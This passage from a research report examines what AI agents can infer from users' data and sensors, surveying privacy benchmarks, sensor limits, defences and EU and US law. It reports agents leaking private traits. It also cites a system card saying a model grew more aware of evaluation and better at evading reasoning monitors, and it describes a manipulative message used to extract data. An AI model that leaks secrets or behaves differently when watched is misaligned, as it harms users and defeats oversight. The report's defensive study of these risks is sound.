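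Participants were mostly curious rather than upset. Their average comfort was 3.97 on a scale from 1 to 5, and they considered 77% of the inferences accurate. But 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Some of those inferences were wrong. One participant had pasted in a job description, and the software treated a detail from it as a fact about the applicant. Others were right but unwelcome, including one about a participant's gender identity, drawn from legal records.

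People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them (average comfort 1.74) than with intrusive inferences they expected (3.17). Comfort also depended on who would use the inference.

| Who would use the inference, and why | All inferences | About relationships | About interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI company, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers, to choose ads | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
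| Other companies' tools, to act for the user | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

The last row is closest to an AI agent and has the lowest scores. Participants who understood the idea wanted to approve each action rather than let a tool act on something it had inferred. But about half found the idea too abstract to distinguish from advertising, so their answers may change as they gain experience with agents. Each question also paired one recipient with one purpose, so the low score for advertisers could reflect a dislike of advertising rather than of the companies that would receive the information.

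The participants were young on average and familiar with AI, and they had typed the source material themselves. One said they had knowingly given up some privacy in return for help with emails. People don't make that kind of choice about how they walk or how often they boil a kettle. Inferences from sensors would probably surprise people more, and this study suggests that people would also like those inferences less.

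### How badly people predict them

Users who agree to share data may not be accepting the likely inferences, because they often don't know what a model can infer. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 240 adults in the United States. Each read four short made-up comments and rated how likely it was that a model could infer each of eight traits, such as age, income and occupation. Only one trait was inferable from each comment. Participants recognised it 48% of the time on average, compared with the 40% expected from random answers.

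People recognised a clue to someone's location 67% of the time but a clue to occupation only 21%. They also worried about traits that the text did not reveal, in one case 57% of the time. So as well as underestimating the models, people often didn't know which details were revealing.

Participants then learned which trait the model had inferred and tried to rewrite the comment to hide it. They succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 50% for ChatGPT. In one comment, a remark about "driving them around" suggested that the writer was a taxi driver. A participant changed it to giving people rides, which kept the clue, while ChatGPT removed the mention of driving. In a sample of the rewrites, paraphrasing was the most common strategy and the least effective. Making the text vaguer or more general worked better.

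The comments were not about the participants' own lives, so they had less reason to be careful. But they knew that the survey was about privacy and which trait they had to hide, which would rarely be true in an ordinary conversation. A rewrite that defeated the model used in 2025 may fail against a stronger one. These results make it hard to treat permission to read data as informed consent to everything an agent might infer from it. This is probably even harder with sensor data, since people can at least reread a comment before they send it.

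### Four policies and their costs

The strictest policy is to refuse to infer anything personal. This prevents some false accusations and makes an agent less useful to a stalker, but it also rules out inferences that people need. When someone falls, the accelerometer in their watch reads close to zero on the way down, jumps at the impact and then hardly changes if they lie still. An agent that refused to infer anything about the wearer's body could not recognize the fall and call for help. Refusal is also hard to apply consistently, because understanding almost any request involves guessing what the person wants.

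A narrower policy allows only the inferences that the task needs. A fall detector may infer that somebody has fallen but should not use their gait to estimate how much alcohol they drink. The older principle of data minimisation limits a system to the data its task needs, and this policy extends that limit to conclusions. Monteiro and colleagues argue that limiting the data is not enough, because the remaining data may still support unwanted inferences. It is hard to decide what a task needs. An agent that plans meals needs to know about a nut allergy, and arguably also about diabetes, pregnancy and an eating disorder.

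An agent could also draw conclusions freely without disclosing them. Users would then be spared the alarm of seeing its mistakes, and anyone looking over their shoulder wouldn't see their secrets. But users can't correct a conclusion they never see. If an AI travel agent wrongly concluded that someone had a heart condition, it might stop suggesting mountain holidays, and the user would not know why. One participant in Monteiro and colleagues' study thought a hidden change in how the system talks to its users would be creepier than a visible recommendation.

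Telling users what their data reveal gives them a chance to correct errors and disconnect a sensor. It also causes the surprise that participants disliked, and a stream of guesses about health and relationships would soon become tiresome. Worse, the data may describe someone other than the user. A man who connects the family's cars to an agent could learn where his wife goes after work.

For most tasks, the second policy seems best, with an exception for serious danger, like the one in OpenAI's video rule. OpenAI treats contacting the police on a frightened user's behalf as overstepping, which makes sense when the user can phone them, but the exception also has to cover users who cannot respond, such as someone who has fallen and lost consciousness. The user and the agent should therefore agree in advance whom to call and how long to wait for an answer. They should also expect false alarms,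 because real falls are rare and dropping a watch on the floor can produce similar sensor data.

None of these policies requires the consent of other people whom the sensors record. A fall detector in an elderly woman's flat may also show when her carer arrives, how long they stay and how often they sit down. Her family could use it to check the carer's hours, although they installed it to detect falls. OpenAI's privacy rule protects people in general, and under its rule on side effects, agents should minimise disruption to people who aren't users. But these rules don't give the carer a way to find out what the agent has concluded or to dispute it. The agent could reduce the problem by reporting only falls and discarding the record of who moved where.

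### An agent and an electricity bill

Suppose Maria asks an agent to lower the electricity bill for the flat she shares with her brother. The agent finds two unusual patterns in the past year's meter readings. Since October, the flat has used an extra 300 watts between midnight and six in the morning, which could mean that someone is ill and using medical equipment. For ten days in August, the flat used almost no electricity, so it could have been empty.

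The agent may not need such detailed readings. A monthly total is enough to compare tariffs that charge one price all day. For a tariff with cheaper nights, the agent also needs to know how much of the total falls in the cheap hours. Software on Maria's device could calculate both figures and send the agent those two numbers each month instead of 1,440 half-hourly readings. However, the agent would then find it harder to spot a faulty heater.

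If the agent does see the half-hourly readings, it can safely conclude that something new runs at night. The extra use is 1.8 kilowatt-hours a night, or about $16 a month at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. The evidence that someone is ill is much weaker. Suppose that one home in 100 has medical equipment that produces this pattern, and that one in ten of the others shows it for another reason, such as a dehumidifier. Among 1,000 homes, 10 would show the pattern because of medical equipment and 99 for other reasons, so a home that shows it has about a 9% chance of having the equipment.

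That probability is too low for the agent to assume that someone is ill, but high enough to affect how it acts. It can recommend a tariff with cheap night rates whatever the cause. It should not switch off the unknown device through a smart plug, because someone may depend on it to breathe. A rule against considering illness would therefore make the agent more dangerous. The agent needs to allow for illness without trying to find out whether anyone is ill.

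Based on the August pattern, the agent could make another saving by turning off the water heater whenever the flat seems empty. But a person ill in bed may also use very little electricity, so the agent should ask first. If the heater's manufacturer receives a record that it was off for ten days, the company can work out that the residents were probably away. This is inferential leakage, in which a reply or action lets its recipient work out a secret that it never states.

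Once the work is done, the agent can store the chosen tariff and the expected saving. It doesn't need to keep "possible illness in the household" or a list of dates when the flat was empty. Lahjouji and Colaco warn that what an agent writes to memory in one session can appear in another, for a different user. If Maria wants the agent to adjust the heater every summer, it could keep her instruction and delete the underlying readings.

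The agent can tell Maria about the electricity rather than the people in the flat. It could say that the flat has used more power at night since October, ask whether she knows what is running, and advise her to check with her brother before switching anything off. She may still learn from this that he is up at night, but she gets what she needs to reduce the bill, and he can decide what to explain. The electricity company needs only her account details and her choice of tariff.

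Maria might then ask whether her brother was at home last weekend. The readings and the recipient would be the same, but the agent would now be monitoring someone who never asked for its help. It should normally decline. If she is worried because he hasn't answered his phone for two days, it can suggest that she ask a neighbour to knock, which would also be more reliable than the meter.

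## How can an agent's inferences and disclosures be tested?

Suppose Maria's brother is ill, and researchers want to know whether her agent would infer or reveal this. They could show the agent the meter readings and ask whether anyone in the flat is ill, which tests inference on request. They could ask it only to lower the bill and check whether it still concludes that someone is ill, which tests unprompted inference. Or they could read its messages to the electricity company and check whether an outsider could tell from them that someone is ill, which tests leakage to others.

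Most of the studies described so far asked models to make inferences. PRIVA-SEE, for instance, told them to look for sensitive information. Such results show what a determined eavesdropper could learn, but they don't reliably predict what an agent will do during a task such as booking a hotel.

### Why one score says little about the others

A model may be able to infer something and never mention it. For *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 288 fictional cases in which a secret can be worked out only by combining several conversations. For example, a user mentions an appointment date in one conversation and a booking code in another, and a directory entry in a third shows that the code stands for counselling at a particular clinic. They kept a case only if at least two of three models could work out the secret from the full history and none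 could do so from a single conversation.

The researchers then gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, ordinary tasks that did not require the secret, such as writing a message about a new payment date. In 22.9% of cases, the model stated the whole secret in at least two of three attempts when it had the full history. When one of six memory systems chose what it saw, the figure was between 5.9% and 13.9%. The researchers had told the model not to volunteer private facts, so a reply that omits the secret doesn't show that the model missed it. Even with the full history, the model reliably completed only 18% of the tasks, so these rates may not apply to a more capable assistant.

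A model can recognise a privacy norm without following it. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity clearly distinguished appropriate from inappropriate sharing, but the model followed the norm in only 57.5% of 200 role-play scenarios. If half of the scenarios called for sharing, a model that always shared would have scored 50%.

A test of outgoing messages can also miss unprompted inferences. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tested 12 models on writing personalised content and found that 35% to 49% of their claims about users, depending on the model, went beyond the evidence. In a small trial with several rounds of conversation, most of the models also kept adding conclusions to their stored profiles, roughly 5 to 15 per round. These conclusions could affect later advice without appearing in a message.

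An agent can leak a secret without inferring it. For example, if it copies a request for "somewhere cold to keep medication" from a user's notes into a hotel booking, the hotel may suspect that the user has diabetes.

### InferPriv

Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of leakage in *InferPriv*. They created ten fictional people, each with 27 statements about their background, preferences and everyday activities. They added three records pointing to one of ten sensitive traits, such as type 1 diabetes, pregnancy, Judaism or low income. An AI assistant then answered a routine message on the person's behalf, for example about a hotel, a flight or a company dinner.

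A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read only the assistant's reply and made at most three guesses about the sender's private traits, without a list to choose from. The researchers scored only the 98 of 100 trait and task combinations in which the assistant could do the task without meeting any need stated in the sensitive records.

Some guesses would be right by chance, so the researchers repeated each task without the three sensitive records. They subtracted the rate of correct guesses in these control runs from the rate with the records. The table shows the results for the second model's first guess. The last two columns are for runs in which the assistant was also told not to overshare.

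| Assistant | Named the trait | Trait guessed | Named the trait, with instruction | Trait guessed, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 23.5% | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 53.7% | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 59.7% | 14.7% | 33.4% |

When given the instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol never named a trait, but the second model still guessed it in about a fifth of cases. Typical clues were requests for a low-salt meal, a seat near the toilet, or a return before sundown on Friday. The assistants often added such requests to be helpful, although the task did not require them.

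Part of the gap arises because a reply counted as naming the trait only if it contained a word from a short list, such as "diabetic" or "Muslim". Mentions of insulin, Torah study or a halal meal therefore counted as clues, though most readers would say they reveal the trait directly. A stricter check would have counted some of these replies as direct disclosures.

A case also counts as a leak in these percentages if any of five replies revealed the trait. For GPT-6.1 Sol with the instruction, a single reply would reveal it roughly 5% to 21% of the time, depending on how similar the five replies were.

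More reasoning reduced open disclosure much more than it reduced clues. Without the instruction, raising GPT-6.1 Sol's reasoning effort from low to high cut how often it named the trait from 18.1% to 4.9% of cases, but the second model's correct guesses fell only from 42.2% to 35.4%. With the instruction, removing the trait's name from the stored records lowered correct guesses only from 21.0% to 20.6%. Deleting the word "diabetes" from an agent's memory therefore gives little protection if the list of medical supplies remains.

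Huang and colleagues treat every such leak as a privacy violation. This is strict, because a traveller with diabetes may want a fridge and not mind if the hotel guesses why. But the assistant could have asked whether the room had a fridge without mentioning medication. It's also unclear how often a person would notice the clues. The second model had instructions to search for private traits, which a hotel clerk would not do. A colleague who knew the sender, however, might need fewer clues.

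### Secrets that affect more than the wording

InferPriv's second model examined the meaning of the reply. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) found that secrets can also affect features such as a reply's length, formatting and style. A model's output depends on everything it has been given, so a secret can slightly change how it answers an unrelated question, creating a side channel in the reply.

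In one study, eight commercial models all refused to reveal a secret number when asked directly. Software trained on many outputs from the same model could still recover short numbers from harmless replies, in most cases far more often than by chance. Longer numbers were harder to recover, and the method largely failed on two of the models.

They also tried to infer facts about users, such as health conditions, from one model's routine messages. At the same false-alarm rate, the trained software detected 14% of the facts and an AI judge that read only the text detected 8%. The difference is modest, and an eavesdropper would need to study the same model in advance and know what kind of secret to look for. Even so, if a judge that reads only the text finds nothing, that does not prove that nothing leaked.

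### PrivacyLens, CIMemories and CI-Work

Three other benchmarks use contextual integrity to test for direct disclosure. PrivacyLens (2024) contains 493 everyday cases. The agent receives a record of steps already taken, such as a calendar search, and must carry out the final action. It fails if, for example, it tells a manager about the user's meeting with another employer.

PrivacyLens has one private item per case, while *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) gives models information about ten fictional people, who each have an average of 147 personal facts and about 45 tasks, such as applying for a loan. A fact may be necessary for one task and inappropriate for another, so a model can't do well by always withholding health information or always sharing it.

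The CIMemories violation score is the share of facts that a model reveals inappropriately at least once across all the tasks. For GPT-5, it was 0.1% after one task, 9.6% after 40, and 25.1% when the model attempted every task five times. The last figure means that GPT-5 inappropriately revealed about a quarter of the facts at least once, not that a quarter of its messages leaked something. This matters to someone who uses the same assistant for years, because leaks add up over many tasks.

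*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) applies the test to office work. An agent searches simulated emails, chats and meeting notes, then writes to a manager, a colleague or an outside company. In the standard version, each of the 125 cases contains four items the recipient needs and four they should not see. Three models appear in both sets of results.

| Model | CIMemories: facts leaked at least once | CIMemories: necessary facts shared | CI-Work: cases with a leak | CI-Work: necessary items shared |
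|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% | 21.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% | 32.2% | 92.8% |

GPT-4o leaked least on both benchmarks but also shared the least necessary information. DeepSeek-R1 showed a more extreme version of this pattern. It leaked in 15.8% of CI-Work cases, the lowest rate of the nine models, but passed on only 53% of the information recipients needed. An agent can therefore have a low leakage score because it withholds information it should share.

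In CI-Work, when GPT-5 was instructed to withhold sensitive information, it leaked some in 21.3% of cases, down from 27.8%, but it also shared only 81% of the necessary items, down from 93%. In InferPriv, a similar instruction reduced task completion by at most about two percentage points, probably because a hotel booking requires fewer details than a business report. Pressure from users increased leaks. When the user listed relevant sources without first removing anything sensitive, GPT-5 leaked information in nearly twice as many cases.

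Larger versions of GPT-4.1 leaked more than smaller ones on CI-Work. Fu and colleagues suggest that small models often miss the sensitive details in long documents, and so don't repeat them. On CIMemories, by contrast, larger models generally leaked less. Training can also reduce leaks. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that a new training method cut a small model's CIMemories score from about 26% to under 5%.

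The models in the table are from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how the best current models would perform. But *AgentCIScope* (2026) describes an agent running on GPT-6 Astra that disclosed inappropriate information when a recruiter asked it to send an update about a job candidate. Such failures therefore still happen, though one example isn't enough to tell how common they are.

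### No test with real sensor data

None of these benchmarks gives an agent real sensor data. The 13 groups of benchmarks that Lahjouji and Colaco compare don't either. Those groups cover databases, documents, tools, memory, conversations, websites and messages between agents. PRIVA-SEE used real phone records, but its models had no other task.

Results from tests on written records may not carry over to sensor data. An agent can recognise "type 1 diabetes" as private because it has seen many discussions of medical privacy. It may not realise that a remark about 300 watts of extra electricity every night could hint at an illness. But an agent that can't interpret the readings may leak less than the written tests suggest.

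A suitable benchmark could use recordings from volunteers' homes and give an agent an ordinary job, such as reducing a bill. Researchers could run each task with the revealing pattern and again with it removed, as InferPriv does with written records. They would also need homes where the same pattern has an innocent cause, to identify agents that draw conclusions from too little evidence. They would have to inspect the agent's searches and stored notes as well as its messages. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that an agent could pass separate tests of its database and its memory, yet copy a private value from one to the other and later send it to another agent.

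### Who decides the right answer?

Researchers need to know the truth to score an inference, but collecting facts about people's illnesses or religion is itself intrusive. They can avoid this problem by using fictional people, whose records may be tidier than real ones. Real participants can also judge whether inferences about them are correct, as they did in PRIVA-SEE, though volunteers may be less private than other people. Wang and colleagues note a lack of real-world data for testing attribute inference.

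Researchers also have to decide what counts as inappropriate. For CIMemories, GPT-5 labelled each combination of fact and task from the viewpoints of three kinds of people, ranging from very private to unconcerned about privacy. The researchers scored only the combinations on which all three agreed. This avoids penalising a model over taste, but it leaves out the disputed cases, where an agent most needs good judgement. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that much of the published dataset has no labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce. Leaving out disputed cases may explain many of the missing labels.

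AI models usually mark the replies too, since people can't read thousands of them. In CI-Work, the AI judge agreed with people 83% to 91% of the time. GPT-5 leaked about 11% of the sensitive items, so the judge's errors could be as large as the leakage itself. Judges also differ in strictness. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared three judges' marks for how well models followed their developers' published rules. Gemini 2.0 Flash was relatively lenient and GPT-4.1 relatively harsh, and both slightly favoured their own answers. Yang and colleagues reduced the influence of any single judge by using judges from three companies and requiring at least two to agree.

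### Sound inference or lucky guess?

A model can be right about someone without any evidence. A guess that a 70-year-old has high blood pressure will often be correct because the condition is common at that age. Researchers can test whether a piece of evidence mattered by removing it and checking if the conclusion changes. They can also ask people whether a conclusion follows from the evidence, regardless of whether the conclusion is true. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), people read conversations and marked each conclusion about the user as sensible, uncertain or unsupported.

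Another approach is to have the model assign a probability to each conclusion. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the conclusions it rates as 80% likely are true. Calibration alone isn't enough, because if 1% of people have a condition, a model that gives everyone a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish those who have the condition from those who don't.

Personalised assistants also depend on the model to separate facts about a user from guesses. *The Personalization Mirage* warns that this self-monitoring can be misleading.

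### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it detects signs of a test. A fictional person with three conspicuous medical records and a hotel to book could easily look like a test. If the model then behaves more cautiously, measured leakage will be lower than in ordinary use.

According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. It was also better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These were general alignment tests, so they don't show that the model leaks more private information when it thinks nobody is checking.

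Researchers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about grading or testing, but OpenAI warns that such thoughts may not remain visible there. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in other settings. A more direct check would be to compare test results with messages that an agent sends for real users. Before reading these messages, researchers would need consent from the users and from anyone else whose secrets the messages might reveal.

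## Which protections exist on devices, in agents and in law?

The most direct protection is to give apps less sensor data, because they can't misuse data they never receive. Google did this in 2021 with Android 12, which limited ordinary apps to 200 motion readings a second.

### Slower motion sensors

The cap stops an app from directly measuring vibrations above 100 Hz, which include most of the sound of speech. It seems to have done little harm to legitimate apps. *Your Camera Can Hear You* reports that fewer than 4% of the apps that used the fastest rate on Android 10 declared the permission for higher rates on Android 12. Apple's limit is even lower. In *Accelerometer sampling rate limits for third-party iOS apps*, an Apple engineer asked why a developer needed more, and said that everyone who had asked before had started with motion-analysis software that only "sort of" worked.

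The cap makes eavesdropping harder but doesn't prevent it. Hu and colleagues could still partly recover speech at 200 readings a second, and even at 167. Mahdad and colleagues recognised a caller's gender from the ear speaker 91% of the time at the capped rate, compared with 98.6% at the phone's full rate. However, their model may have learned partly from how the person held the phone. *Glitch in Time* (2024) concluded that the cap is inadequate against sophisticated eavesdropping.

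The permission for higher rates adds little protection, because Android grants it without prompting the user. A developer who declares it gets a warning from the programming tools and may face closer review by Google's app store. *From Profiling to Parameterization* recorded 404 to 502 readings a second on six phones running Android 12 to 16, probably because its test app had declared the permission.

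The cap also applies only to the usual interface to the motion sensors. An app with camera permission can receive motion data at a higher rate through Android's camera software, which collects the data to steady the picture. When the user turns off the microphone for the whole phone, Android limits every app to 200 readings a second, including those that have declared a need for more.

Hu and colleagues propose asking the user before an app can take more than 50 readings a second. Without permission, an app could then measure frequencies only up to 25 Hz, well below the pitch of any normal voice. A pedometer would still work, because people take only about two steps a second, but a game that uses tilt for steering might feel less responsive. The limit would not hide a driver's route from a method such as *PinMe*.

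*A Side-channel Analysis of Sensor Multiplexing for Covert Channels and Application Profiling* (2021) suggests a different reform, in which the operating system, not the app, chooses the sampling rate. Android could then send readings to a game more often than to a pedometer, though it would need a reliable way to tell what each app was for.

### Browser limits and added noise

Browsers restrict websites more than phones restrict apps. Chrome gives a page at most 60 motion readings a second and rounds acceleration to the nearest 0.1 metres per second squared. The rate limit has little effect on most sites, because an ordinary screen also refreshes about 60 times a second. It removes nearly all traces of speech but leaves traces of typing, since a tap tilts the phone relatively slowly. The 2017 PIN study, for example, used readings from a web page.

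Chrome's experimental light-sensor feature rounds brightness to the nearest 50 lux. The method that produced pictures of a hand on a tablet relied on much smaller changes, so the rounding would probably defeat it. A page could still dim itself in a dark room, which is the feature's main purpose.

Browsers usually send a page one update on mouse movement per screen refresh. Chrome also lets a page request the positions in between, so that drawing programs can produce smooth lines. The limit therefore mainly saves processing and does not reliably prevent a site from getting more detail.

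Another option is to add random noise to the readings. A step shakes a phone far more than a caller's voice does, so noise could mask the voice and leave the step count almost unchanged. Apps that need fine measurements, such as a spirit level, would become less accurate.

Noise protects poorly when the same event is recorded many times. Averaging N recordings shrinks the noise by a factor of √N, provided the noise in each is independent. If the noise is ten times as strong as the trace of a PIN, averaging 100 entries of that PIN would make the noise only as strong as the trace.

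### What a permission prompt leaves out

A permission prompt lets the user either give an app full access to a sensor or block it completely. Apple requires the prompt to say why the app wants a resource, such as the photo library, while Android's prompt names only the resource. Apple and Google also require developers to declare publicly what data their apps collect and share. But Radway and colleagues point out that neither company can check what happens on a developer's servers. Google tells developers that "only you possess all the information required" to complete its declaration form.

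Radway and colleagues want their proposed warnings about what an app could infer to appear when the app first asks for access and repeatedly afterwards. They also want AI companies to change their acceptable use policies for language models to address systems like PRIVA-SEE.

Such a warning would be useful because people are poor at predicting what can be inferred from their data. But the PRIVA-SEE participants who became more cautious had just read specific claims about themselves, some of them embarrassing. A general notice that photos may reveal health or income would be easier to ignore. A warning that a game could infer typing from motion sensors would be accurate about the data but misleading about most games. Frequent prompts would also interrupt legitimate apps and teach people to tap "Allow" without reading.

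### Photos and text that mislead a model

People can also alter what they share. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, built GeoShift, which edits a photo so that a model places it somewhere else. The software looks for a distant place with similar vegetation, climate and buildings, then changes a few small clues to match. In a picture of a ship in San Diego, it replaced the American flag with an Australian one and changed the word "Berkeley" to "Sydney".

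They tested it on 525 outdoor photos without famous landmarks. The table shows how many photos two models located to within a kilometre.

| Version of the photo | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.0% | 25.7% |
| Edited | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Edited, counting the best of three guesses | 5.1% | 9.0% |

Removing the revealing clues was much less effective, and GPT-5 mini still scored 10.9%. A model can still use the other details when a street sign is removed, but a false sign can lead it to discard them.

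Both models in the test are small, fast versions, so the results don't show how well GeoShift would work against the strongest models. In 65% of GeoShift's failures, the model detected that the clues conflicted and rejected the edits. A stronger model would probably do this more often, particularly if it had several photos from the same place with different false locations. The better version of GeoShift also sends the original photo to Google's models for editing. With a version that planned the edits on the user's own computer, Gemini could still locate 9.3% of photos.

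The edits can also harm other people. They may mislead friends and journalists who rely on a sign in a photo, and a stalker who believes the false location could turn up in somebody else's town.

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to protect written comments. One part rewrites the words that reveal a trait, and another adds a string of characters that makes a model refuse to answer questions about the writer. Together, they cut the share of correct inferences on four open models from about 50% to below 5%, or to between 13% and 16% if the attacker guesses at random whenever the model refuses.

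The added string has to be tailored to a particular model or one much like it. Finding it requires access to the model's internal probabilities, so Yan and colleagues could not produce one for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rewriting alone reduced those models' accuracy from 68–71% to 24–42%. An eavesdropper could also notice the odd string and delete it.

Rewriting comments works best for hiding traits with many possible values. On one open model, it cut the share of correct guesses from 74% to 7% for location, but only from 51% to 41% for income. After posting a rewritten comment, a person can't revise copies that others have saved, and later models can still analyze those copies.

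### Giving an agent less data

An AI agent needs some accurate information to do its job, so false clues are rarely an option and data minimisation is more practical. In *AirGapAgent*, Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) divided the work between two models. The first receives the user's whole profile and the task, and selects the relevant facts. The second receives only those facts and communicates with outside parties. The researchers rejected random noise because it makes data less useful even for recipients who should have them.

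The separation matters when an outsider tries to manipulate the agent. In one example, the outsider claims that aliens are invading and that it needs the user's private information to save the Earth. An ordinary agent running on Gemini Ultra protected 94% of private information in normal use but only 45% after a single manipulative message. AirGapAgent protected 97%, because the outsider never communicates with the model that has access to all the user's data.

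The first model can still misjudge what a task needs. The test used invented profiles of labelled facts, such as a name or a peanut allergy, which are easier to sort than a year of emails or meter readings. Recipients can also still infer private facts from what they are told. For example, a restaurant that learns of a strict diet might guess the illness behind it.

*AskWearables* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies data minimisation to fitness trackers and similar devices. The software gives an agent a calculated answer instead of the readings. A language model that receives only the agent's question turns it into a structured query. Ordinary code then checks the query against what the user has allowed for that agent and purpose, calculates the result, and releases the least detailed version that is sufficient. For example, the software might tell a scheduling assistant that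 its user slept less than usual, but not how many hours they slept.

They compared this with giving the agent the full record and with giving it unrestricted tools for looking up data. The table combines results from nine models.

| | Full record | Unrestricted tools | AskWearables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, main test | 83% | 82% | 97% |
| Correct answers, public question set | 56% | 55% | 50% |
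| Privacy tests with a leak | 55.0% | 23.7% | 0.3% |
| Typical amount of data received, in characters | 11,630 | 666 | 934 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from weaker models, which are bad at arithmetic over weeks of numbers. On the public questions, GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy fell from 65% with the full record to 45% with AskWearables, and Claude Fable 5.2's fell from 67% to 52%. One common cause was that the software answered "how many days" questions with only a yes or no. After Kodathala and colleagues changed this and other rules, six open models scored 55% on a new set of public questions, both with AskWearables and with the full record. The researchers did not repeat that test with the strongest models.

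The leak rates are weak evidence about an agent's judgement, because in every privacy test the software withheld all the information that would have counted as a leak. An agent could fail only by making something up, as one did when it told a manager that the user had slept "about 5 hours" although it had received no figure. The tests do confirm that the restrictions worked. The three strongest models leaked at most once in 20 attempts in any arrangement.

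AskWearables also allows some inferences. Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge that even a vague answer about temperature or heart rhythm can hint at an illness or a phase of the menstrual cycle. An agent could combine many small answers to rebuild much of the record. The software can limit the number of answers per day, but the study did not test that limit.

Another approach keeps the data at home. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes HomeLLaMA, an assistant that runs on a computer in the house. The researchers used GPT-4 to write thousands of example commands and label the devices each one involved, then trained a small model on them. HomeLLaMA chose suitable devices better than two other local assistants and about as well as GPT-3.5, but worse than assistants built on GPT-4.

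If the user rejects a plan, HomeLLaMA can ask permission to consult a model in the cloud. It removes personal details from the command and mixes it with invented ones, so the cloud company might receive a request to dim the bedroom lights alongside four decoys. GPT-4 identified the real commands far less often than it would have without decoys, and its success rate fell as more were added. A classifier trained for the purpose might do better. In a trial with ten people, requests to the cloud fell almost to zero by the fiftieth conversation, as the assistant learned their preferences.

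HomeLLaMA protects a household from a cloud company, but it doesn't protect household members from one another. The assistant still builds a profile of their habits, and whoever controls the computer may be able to read it.

### Inferred facts in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has stricter rules for data that reveal certain sensitive facts, including health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. An organisation generally needs explicit consent or another listed justification to process such data. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice decided in case C-184/20 that these rules can also cover data that reveal such facts only by inference.

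The case concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that put officials' declarations of interests online, including the name of a spouse or partner. A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but together with the official's name it can reveal sexual orientation. The court therefore ruled that publishing the partner's name counted as processing sensitive data.

Later rulings were similarly broad. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court said the rules apply whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company wanted it. In 2024 it decided that an online order for pharmacy medicines is health data even if the customer may be buying them for somebody else. A company that infers illness from electricity use could not easily escape the rules by arguing that its model is often wrong.

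It is less clear how far this applies before anyone has drawn the inference. Half-hourly meter readings can suggest illness, but if every reading counted as health data, companies would need a special justification for ordinary billing. The American legal scholar Daniel Solove argued in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024) that inference makes nearly all data potentially sensitive, so lawmakers should regulate harmful uses instead of categories of data. That approach would suit sensor readings better, but a company could collect them freely until somebody showed a risk of harm.

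In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. A leaked draft would have limited the stricter rules to data that directly reveal a sensitive fact, which would have undone much of the 2022 ruling. The Commission left that change out of the published proposal.

The published version would still loosen the rules in other ways. It would let developers leave some sensitive data in AI systems if they had tried to keep the data out and removing them would take disproportionate effort. It would also make clear that data are not personal for an organisation with no reasonable means of identifying the person. A company holding motion readings without names attached might claim that its data are not personal, but the virtual-reality study shows that movements alone can identify people if labelled recordings of them are available.

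The GDPR also exempts purely personal and household activities. If Maria used her agent to track her brother's movements at home, he would probably have no claim against her under the GDPR, but the regulation would still apply to the company that processed the readings.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of moving. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it applies to software that judges an employee's mood from the rhythm of their typing, but not from the words they type. Pain and tiredness don't count as emotions, so an employer may still use a system that detects drowsy drivers. The Act also bans using biometric data to sort individuals by inferred religion, political opinions or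 sexual orientation.

### Health data and inferences in US law

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, covers organisations such as hospitals and insurers. It does not cover most data from consumer wearables. Kodathala and colleagues point to two other protections. A federal rule treats an unauthorised disclosure by a health app as a data breach, and Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 requires consent to collect or share consumer health data.

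The Washington law explicitly covers health information that a company infers from other data, for example with machine learning. It would therefore apply to a shop that works out from purchases that a customer is pregnant. A company may still collect the data it needs to provide a service the customer has asked for, so it is open to argument which data an agent's task requires.

California counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people who ask a company what it holds about them are entitled to see these inferences, including those the company generated itself. This lets people discover mistakes, but only if they know which company to ask.

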